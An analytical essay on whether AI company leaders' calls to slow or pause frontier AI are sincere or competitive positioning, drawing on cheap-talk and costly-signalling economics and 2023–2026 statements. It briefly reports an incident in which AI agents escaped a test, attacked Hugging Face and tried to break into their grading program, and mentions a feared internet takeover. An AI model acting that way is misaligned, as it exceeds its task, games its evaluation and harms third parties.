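# Cheap talk and safety rhetoric by AI developers: how to tell sincere calls for restraint from competitive positioning

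## What AI companies have said about slowing down, and why it is disputed

Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could do catastrophic harm, and some have said that its development should slow down. Their companies have kept building more capable systems during that time. Some observers take the statements as honest warnings from people who know the technology well. Others think the statements serve the companies' interests, for instance by making their products sound powerful or by inviting regulation that weaker competitors could not afford. Legislators and voters usually have to decide how much weight to give these statements before anyone can check them.

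The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can take on the most complex tasks. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose founders left OpenAI in 2021; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also counts the younger firms Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among the major Western labs.

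Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If he is right, a developer could fall behind a rival by stopping alone for half a year, or overtake one by persuading everyone else to stop.

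### Five things that people call a pause

Executives and reporters use "pause" and "slowdown" for at least five different things, which cost the speaker very different amounts.

- Stopping training: the company halts the computation that gives a new model its abilities, for a stated time or until it has met some condition.
- Delaying a release: the model exists, but the public cannot use it yet. Meta held back Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, for several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). A release delay need not slow research, since the company can go on using the model internally and training the next one.
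- Pacing: the company slows the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping development. The word came into use in this sense in July 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that month that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but did see a need to pace, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) records.
- Asking governments for the means to pause later: in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests American support for building such tools and does not ask anyone to slow down now.
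- Asking rivals to stop: the speaker addresses the whole industry, or the companies ahead of the speaker. This costs nothing if the speaker has nothing to stop.

In practice these labels get confused. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reported a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described both. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with the delay, because he rejects a halt to development as a whole but accepts a short one for a single model. A reader who saw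 only the headlines, however, could easily credit Anthropic with more than it had announced, or accuse it of abandoning a commitment it never made.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. None of the large developers announced a pause.

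Musk signed the letter after registering a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month. He presented the company to the public in July. xAI had no model comparable to GPT-4, so a pause on training more powerful models would have held back its future competitors while it hired staff and bought chips. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, so he may have sincerely believed in a pause that would also have benefited his company.

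On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second document, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. People often cite it together with the March letter, but it included no request for companies to slow down or take any other specific action, so a developer could sign it and start a training run the same day without breaking any promise.

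### 12 September 2026

The subject of slowing down came up again in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic issued a statement in June and the staff letter followed in July. AI agents belonging to OpenAI also broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which alarmed much of the industry. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The executives' statements came a few days later, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). The midterm elections were then less than eight weeks away, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems.

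In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which he said had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

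Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Investors can find that claim reassuring, and critics can use it to support their case.

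*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay. Musk quoted it about an hour after it appeared, with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Hassabis replied at 7 p.m., nine hours after the essay appeared, calling the direction correct and saying that "the details need working through".

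The agreement was too general to settle much. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects later remarks in which Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that safety measures such as monitoring were worth their significant costs. Neither he nor Musk nor Hassabis named a rate, a date or a model that his company would hold back.

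Amodei also explained why he had not backed a slowdown before. He publicly opposed a pause in October 2023, and he wrote in the essay that the idea "made little sense" at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment, meaning how to make a system's behaviour match human intentions, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in instructive ways, and he thinks another year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

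This argument is reasonable, but the 2023 letter did propose that laboratories use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Amodei now proposes something similar. The disagreement is over whether anyone could have written good protocols before seeing the failures they had to prevent.

### The dissenters

Two of the industry's most powerful executives refused to support an industry-wide slowdown. On Tuesday 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He argued that companies face "significant liability" for harm and that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions. He cited the delay of Muse as proof, writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide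 slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the passage more fully.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke the same day at a conference where Amodei had just repeated the case for slowing down. Huang said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called speed versus safety a false choice.

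The dissenters accept pauses as long as each company decides for itself when to take one. Their argument is strongest for faults that customers would notice, and weaker for harm to people who never bought the product, as in the Hugging Face attack. Of their mechanisms, only liability could apply there. If motive is a reason to discount Amodei's call for restraint, it is also a reason to discount Huang's call for speed, because the dissenters have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, and Meta would have to live with any limit that its competitors designed.

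Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to leaving control of the process to a handful of companies.

### Warning or positioning

The writer Scott Alexander (2026) gave the fullest defence of the executives' honesty in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He rejects three cynical explanations as clearly false: that talk of danger advertises the product, that it distracts from present harms such as plagiarism, and that it aims at regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points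 out that the executives voiced these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate.

People who agree on little else see the companies' calls for restraint as competitive positioning. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, worries that a slowdown would let China catch up. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the world would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

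Dave Karpf, by contrast, wants more government regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he complains that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since they would impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He adds that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked for a slower race. The timing fits the suspicion of self-interest, since a slower pace in September 2026 would have helped Anthropic keep its lead, whereas a freeze in March 2023 would have kept it behind OpenAI.

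Yet Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Alexander's evidence from 2013 is about what Amodei fears, so it cannot rebut Karpf's objection, which is about whom the proposals help. Much of the public dispute is misdirected in the same way, because one side defends a belief that the other has not denied.

### Three separate questions

With any such statement, it helps to ask whether the speaker believes it, whether it tells listeners anything they did not know, and whether it changes what the company does.

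Belief, informativeness and conduct each need a different kind of evidence. The best evidence of what people believe is what they said or wrote before they could profit from saying it. A statement doesn't help distinguish executives who want restraint from those who don't if both would have posted the same words on the same day, even when the words are sincere. Judging conduct requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done if its chief executive had said nothing. Companies can also hold back without calling for restraint, as Meta did with Muse.

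The three questions have different answers for Amodei's September essay. Karpf and Alexander both think he believes what he wrote. But readers learn little about him from the essay, because, as Karpf notes, those who already think Amodei responsible will find responsible leadership in it, and those who think him a huckster "will read it as more hucksterdom". Karpf's test of seriousness was delaying the sale of shares to the public, which Anthropic did not do. OpenAI had announced such a delay five days before Karpf wrote, citing safety, and he still did not believe Altman, presumably because a company can have other reasons to put off a share sale.

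Anthropic has taken some steps in line with Amodei's essay. By the end of November, it had begun working with embedded evaluators and had postponed one training run. But we can't tell from either step how fast the company would have moved if he had never written the essay.

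## When free statements carry information

Most of what AI executives said about slowing down in September 2026 was cheap talk in the economists' sense. The executives gave up nothing by speaking, their words bound no company, and outsiders could not check them at the time. Such statements may still deserve legislators' attention. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners act on what they hear, and that their actions affect the speaker. If a listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

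Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. Suppose Sally would find the easy job boring if her ability were high and the demanding job stressful if it were low. Then she can tell the employer her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it whether or not it was true. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants listeners to believe it if and only if it is true.

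An AI developer's warnings are like Sally's claim in the second case if the company would want legislators to think the danger is high even if it knew the danger was low. Usually the answer is less clear-cut, because the company wants legislators to be roughly right but to lean a little in its favour.

### A sender, a receiver and a bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this middle ground. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender cannot commit to telling the truth, and the receiver cannot commit in advance to a way of responding. They also want different actions, and the sender's bias is the gap between the action the sender would like and the one a fully informed receiver would choose.

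Crawford and Sobel proved that a biased sender never reports the exact truth. The sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired them. The theorem stands.)

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the standard example in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. Let the risk from AI be a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer knows t. A legislator has to choose how strict the rules should be, a number a, without knowing t. The legislator wants strictness to match the risk, so its loss is (a − t)². The developer wants rules that are stricter by b than the legislator wants, so its loss is (a − t − b)².

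With a bias of b = 0.1, a developer that knew the risk was 0.4 would report 0.5 if the legislator took its reports at face value. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then add another 0.1, and so on, so exact reports cannot stay credible.

Now suppose that the developer can say only "low" or "high", and that the dividing line lies at some risk x. On hearing "low", the legislator knows that the risk is between 0 and x and sets strictness at the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "high", the legislator chooses (1 + x)/2. For this to be stable, a developer whose risk is exactly x must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise developers just to one side of the line would switch. That developer wants strictness of x + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the legislator's two choices:

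x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 1/4

The solution is x = 0.3. The legislator acts as if the risk were 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A developer at the dividing line, with a risk of 0.3, wants the legislator to act as if the risk were 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both responses, so the developer is indifferent. A developer with a risk of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but its only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would move the legislator to 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to what it wants, it truthfully says "low". A developer with a risk of 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "high".

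With b = 0.1, the developer could not credibly use a third word, because the same indifference condition requires each interval to be 4b wider than the one below it. Three intervals would take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the whole scale is only 1 long. With two words, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, which falls to zero when the bias reaches 0.25, so the developer's words convey nothing at that bias or above.

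| Developer's bias | Messages that survive | Dividing lines | Legislator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact reports | none | 0 |
| 0.05 | three | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | two | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | two | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | one, which conveys nothing | none | 0.083 |

With a bias b of 0.1, letting the developer choose between two crude messages cuts the legislator's average loss by almost two thirds, compared with having no information. The developer gains too, since its average loss is the legislator's plus b². Both would be better off if the developer were less biased, or if the legislator could be sure that it was.

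At every level of bias, the model also has an equilibrium in which the legislator ignores whatever the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In practice, they write, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

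### Which way the developer leans

In the example, "low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. When a developer tends to exaggerate risk, its reassurances are therefore more precise than its warnings.

The pattern reverses for a developer that wants lighter rules than the risk justifies. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, the dividing line is at 0.7, and the legislator acts as if the risk were 0.35 after hearing "low" and 0.85 after hearing "high". "Low" now covers anything from no risk to a fairly serious one, so "high" is the more precise message. If Jensen Huang has an interest in light rules for the buyers of Nvidia's chips, his view in September that no new laws were needed carried little information, while an admission that the chips' main use had become dangerous would have carried a lot.

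So a listener has to decide which way Anthropic leans before judging how informative a warning from Dario Amodei is. David Sacks, who suspects a bid for regulatory capture, should treat the warning as the vague message, while someone who thinks strict rules would mostly cost Anthropic sales should treat it as the precise one. AI companies have commercial reasons to lean either way, and a company's lean can change as it overtakes its rivals or falls behind them.

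Listeners who cannot tell which way a speaker is biased face a harder problem, and so does an honest speaker. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is biased. Unbiased senders can reveal the exact truth only when the true value is low enough. When it is high, the receiver cannot distinguish their reports from the exaggerated reports of biased senders. A sincere developer can therefore say credibly that a danger is small. If the danger is large, its words alone will not distinguish it from a developer that is positioning itself competitively, and it would need to do something that the other would not find worth copying.

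A warning can still convey some information if it may provoke a reaction that the speaker would dislike. States that come to see another state as hostile may arm, change alliances or strike first. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) uses a model of crises between states to show that even diplomatic cheap talk between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions. For AI companies, the comparable risk is that legislators take the warning more seriously than the speaker wanted. A chief executive who describes the technology as a threat to humanity may want mild rules and get something closer to the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders favoured. This risk makes such warnings somewhat more informative, unless the speaker is confident that Congress will do nothing.

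### When several audiences are listening

Investors, customers, employees and rival companies also read what a developer tells legislators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less so.

Suppose a developer knows whether a serious danger is near or distant, and we score how much it gains with each audience by telling the truth instead of lying. Legislators respond to alarm with rules that burden the developer's rivals. With them, telling the truth scores 3 if the danger is near and −1 if it is distant, so in private the developer would always say the danger is near. Investors dislike danger, so their scores are reversed, and in private the developer would always tell them the danger is distant. Neither audience could therefore believe a private statement. But a public statement reaches both, and the two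 scores add up to 2 whether the danger is near or distant, so the developer does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest as a possible case a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

Investors keep the developer honest only if they dislike news of danger. If they hear "our models may soon be dangerously powerful" as a promise of future profits, they reward alarm just as the legislators do. Telling the truth when the danger is distant then scores −1 with both audiences, so the developer will always say that the danger is near. Much of the argument about whether AI companies' warnings are marketing comes down to how investors react to them.

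A second audience can also prevent honest communication that would have happened in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of treaty negotiations, where public statements might be only "vacuous posturing". The same could happen in talks between AI developers about slowing down. Each developer may be willing to tell the others privately what it could accept, but unwilling to say so in front of its shareholders.

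Sometimes a speaker does best by telling nobody anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two employees who both hope for the same promotion. The boss keeps quiet about who will get it, because the other employee would leave if she knew, while both will stay if each thinks she has a good enough chance. An AI company may likewise want to keep both employees who would quit over recklessness and investors who would sell over a slowdown. It can do this by making a statement that each group can read as it pleases.

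Vague language can be honest. Jeremy Stein (1989) applied the Crawford and Sobel model to the US Federal Reserve and found that its announcements about future policy can be credible but cannot be completely precise. The Fed would be tempted to shade an exact figure to its advantage, whereas a broad range leaves less room for small lies. An AI company's warning may be vague for the same reason. It still carries information if it rules something out. In the worked example, "high" excludes every risk below 0.3, while the boss's silence excludes nothing.

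Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory study with one sender and several receivers, Battaglini and Makarov found that senders passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it allows only babbling. Adding a receiver also changed what senders told the existing ones.

### Speakers with a track record

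The models so far involve a single statement, but AI executives speak every few weeks. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a listener who deals with the same speaker many times and is unsure of the speaker's motives. Speakers can become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. But this also gives speakers with bad motives a reason to be accurate, until they can gain more by using their reputation to deceive.

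A record of true statements is stronger evidence of sincerity when the developer had more reason to lie. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be a sincere type, which always tells the truth, or a positioning type, which tells the truth on small matters four times out of five. After three accurate statements on small matters, the chance that the developer is sincere rises from 50 percent to about 66 percent. If the positioning type always tells the truth on small matters, that chance stays at 50 percent however long the record gets. Listeners have the most reason to be careful when a trusted speaker makes an unusually high-stakes claim, such as one just before a share sale or a vote in Congress.

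A record also needs statements that can turn out to be wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI reaching recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. The forecast has a deadline, but one outcome will hardly show whether 60 percent was a good estimate. Amodei's fear of an internet takeover within six to twelve months also has a deadline, but if no takeover happens, he can say that precautions worked. Forecasts of model capabilities are easier to score. In June, Anthropic predicted that in 2027 AI systems might manage tasks that take a person weeks, and METR, an outside evaluator, regularly measures this.

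Even speakers who dislike lying may exaggerate. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers incur a penalty for each falsehood but still inflate their claims, and listeners expect this and discount what they say. If a developer stopped exaggerating, legislators would discount its honest claims too, at least until they noticed the change.

### Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026

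Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates all these difficulties. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research body the company set up in March. Most of it is about how much AI already speeds up AI development. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. They wrote that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but gave no date.

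Outsiders could not check Anthropic's internal figures, but Favaro and Clark wrote that the eightfold increase in lines of code was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A reader who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating has more reason to trust this admission than the figure itself.

Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. They said the institute would help build systems that let developers verify that others had stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They added that one laboratory could pause alone immediately, but that this would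 accomplish much less because it would mainly change who was in the lead.

Journalists and analysts described the statement differently. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) led with the warning and reported that the company planned to take the subject to lawmakers. Scientific American wrote that developers "should be ready to slow down" and quoted the sentence about the option in full. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" just as it prepared to go public. The Internet Governance Project also quoted the sentence but described the statement as reviving the 2023 call for a pause.

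Blume and colleagues found that a little random error in transmission can improve communication between a biased sender and a receiver. The errors here weren't random, because dropping the word "option" always made the statement stronger. One consequence appears in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It sets out the conditions that Favaro and Clark attached, but then treats Anthropic's release of two new models on 9 June as a departure from a "public call to halt frontier R&D" that Anthropic had not made.

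The same analysis has a better argument about audiences. On 1 June, three days before the statement, Anthropic had confidentially filed papers for a share sale, and figures that document a danger also show investors how capable its models are. If investors read the figures that way, Anthropic had no reason to play down the danger for their sake.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence made the broadest accusation, arguing that Anthropic was offering talk of a pause to people who were worried and continued progress to everyone else, without committing to anything. They said the same of OpenAI, which days later published a post by Sam Altman and a colleague about an international organisation that could slow development "when needed". As evidence, they cited Clark's CNN interview, in which he answered a question about a pause by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and would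 keep building it.

Clark also said that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that people might one day want to take their foot off the gas. This is the position in the written statement, and defenders of Anthropic replied that it is not evasive. Someone who expects AI to turn out well with sensible precautions will see a pause today as a great loss and the ability to pause later as one of those precautions. Only someone who expects disaster on the present course has to want both a pause today and the ability to pause later.

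The defenders are right that the position is coherent, and that asking for a way to slow down differs from asking to slow down now. But a developer that never intended to slow down could make the same request without giving anything up. Anthropic's promise to slow down would take effect only once a verification system existed, and nobody had built one. The Internet Governance Project doubts that anyone will, because working out what such a system needs is easier than getting rival states to commit to it. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the statement. Both can be present, and the text does not help readers tell how Anthropic would act if the two conflicted.

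### Reading the wording

It helps to establish what a speaker has said before asking about motives. Whether anyone could later show that a company broke its word depends on four details, and the June statement is a useful case for testing them.

- Subject: who would slow down? Favaro and Clark included Anthropic, but only together with other well-resourced laboratories in several countries. That is more than a call for "the industry" to show restraint, and less than a decision about Anthropic's own next model.
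- Act: what would stop, and how far? "Slow or temporarily pause" covers everything from a halt in training to a barely noticeable change of pace. Without a rate or a named activity, almost any later conduct would fit.
- Threshold: what would start the slowdown, and what would end it? Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They did not supply any of the three. Their one condition concerned the conduct of other developers, not a level of danger.
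- Date: by when? The institute promised to hold conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies "in the coming months" and to publish what came out of them. It set no deadline for the verification systems on which everything else depended.

The open letter of March 2023 does much better on most of these points because it specified who should stop, what they should stop and for how long, so anyone could check whether the laboratories had complied. But a precise demand on other people requires no more sacrifice from the signer than a vague one, and Musk could sign the letter without having anything to stop.

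## What makes restraint hard to fake

Economists call an act a costly signal if an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating it. A company that delays a product usually loses something, so a delay looks like better evidence of sincerity than a signature on an open letter. The loss alone doesn't prove sincerity, though, because a company that only wants to look responsible may also find the delay worthwhile.

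### Schooling as a signal

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which showed that employers could sensibly pay educated workers more even if education taught them nothing useful. Employers can see applicants' schooling but not their productivity. In one example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive workers y, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive ones only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of schooling and 1 to everybody else.

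Reaching the required level therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. If the level is above 1, less productive workers will not enrol, because the schooling would cost them more than the raise. More productive workers pay half as much, so they will enrol if the level is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants correctly, and the employers' belief that educated workers produce more proves true. If schooling cost both groups the same, no requirement could sort them.

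According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), signalling works only through behaviour that carries "real net costs when faked". Faking the behaviour must therefore cost an imitator more than they gain from being believed.

### When a delay separates two companies

In this idealised example, there are two AI developers. The sincere developer wants restraint even if it loses something by it, while the positioning developer wants only the benefits of seeming to want restraint. Each must decide whether to delay a model by a month, which would cost it 10 in lost sales. The sincere developer values the added safety at 6, so its net cost is 4. The positioning developer does not value the added safety, so its net cost is 10. Observers regard any developer that delays as responsible, and this reputation is worth R to the developer because it makes recruitment easier and regulators friendlier.

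| Value of being believed (R) | Sincere company | Positioning company | What a delay tells observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | releases on time | releases on time | nobody delays |
| Between 4 and 10 | delays | releases on time | the company is sincere |
| Above 10 | delays | delays | nothing |

The two types act differently in the middle row, which economists call separating, and alike in the other two, which they call pooling.

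When the public comes to admire caution more, R rises, and a delay that used to prove sincerity may stop proving it. Approval of caution already seems high in the United States. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. If R passes 10, both companies delay. That satisfies legislators who only want slower releases, but those who want to know which company they could trust without supervision can no longer tell from the delay.

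The loss is more gradual if observers realise that some companies are imitating. Suppose they start out thinking the two types equally likely, and approve of each company in proportion to how likely they think it is to be sincere. At R = 15, a lone imitator would gain the full 15 and lose 10 by delaying, so imitation would be worthwhile. If every positioning company imitated, each would gain only 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would lose. In equilibrium, half of the positioning companies delay, and a delay raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50 to 67 percent. All positioning companies delay only when R reaches 20, and observers then learn nothing from a delay.

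Observers can also ask for a longer delay. If every further month has the same costs and benefits as the first, a delay separates the types when R is between 4 and 10 times the number of months. At R = 20, the delay must be longer than two months and shorter than five, so a sincere company has to give up twice as much to prove itself as at R = 10. Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 came when the public, legislators and rival executives were all discussing restraint, so each week of it is probably weaker evidence than a week would have been in 2022.

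### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, had drawn a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). His "signals" are statements and acts whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A deceitful government can send one as easily as an honest one can. "Indices" are statements and acts that observers believe are closely tied to a government's capabilities or intentions. An intercepted private message can be an index, because its author did not write it for the people now reading it.

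Spence borrowed the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis but changed their meaning somewhat. In *Job Market Signaling*, a signal is a trait that applicants can change at a cost, such as their schooling, and an index is one they cannot change, such as their age. The difference can cause confusion. A costly act that Spence would call a signal may persuade people because it is hard to separate from the truth, which is the reason Jervis gave for why indices persuade.

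The executives' posts of 12 September 2026 were signals in Jervis's sense. The recording of Dario Amodei's 2013 debate about superintelligence is an index in both senses, since he can no longer change it and had no AI company to promote at the time. Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit may also be indices. How a company divides its chips between safety research and training more capable models would be a good index of its priorities if outsiders could see it.

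Jervis also described how governments manipulate indices once they know that others rely on them. An AI company could do the same. If legislators judged developers by the number of people working on safety, a company could give some of its engineers new job titles. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises this problem for companies that want to show good intentions. It lists three things to ask about a signal: how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for, how its meaning depends on context, and how perverse incentives change that meaning over time. A long safety document used to show that skilled people had spent weeks on a problem, but it is probably weaker evidence now that a company can have an AI model draft one in an afternoon.

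### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments have a similar difficulty when they want an adversary to believe that they would fight. Fearon distinguished two ways to do this in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise that they would suffer for abandoning, for instance because voters would punish them. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they cannot recover whatever happens next, such as by mobilising troops.

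A sunk cost is persuasive only because a leader who cared less would not have spent the money. It does not change the leader's later choices, because the money is gone either way. Tying hands does change them, because even leaders who have lost interest in the promise may keep it to avoid the penalty for breaking it.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. One attraction of tying hands is that a leader who keeps the promise avoids the penalty.

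The credibility of an AI developer's promise depends on both the penalty for breaking it and the chance of being caught. Suppose a company that breaks a public promise to delay would lose 12 in customers and lawsuits, but outsiders catch only half of all breaches. The expected penalty is then 6. If the promise is worth 8 to a company that is only positioning itself, the company will make the promise and break it, for an average gain of 2. It would not actually delay for the same reward, because delaying would cost it 10. Observers could therefore trust a completed delay but not an announced one.

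Now suppose outsiders catch every breach. Breaking the promise costs 12 and keeping it costs 10, so a positioning company that had made the promise would keep it. But with a reward of only 8, it would not make the promise in the first place. If greater public approval raised the reward to 11, the company would make the promise and keep it. Legislators would then learn nothing about the company's motives from the promise, but they would still get the delay. For this reason, a company's written rule to stop training at some danger sign could be useful to legislators even if they distrust the company.

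Many acts combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money and also improves a country's chances if war comes. When a model of crisis bargaining includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Much of what AI companies spend on safety is similarly mixed. Research that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably costs money but also makes the model easier to sell, so a company seeking a competitive advantage may pay for it without caring about the danger.

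### Four ways of paying

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) extended Fearon's two mechanisms to four by distinguishing when the sender incurs a cost from whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters can use them if war comes, which offsets some of the expense.

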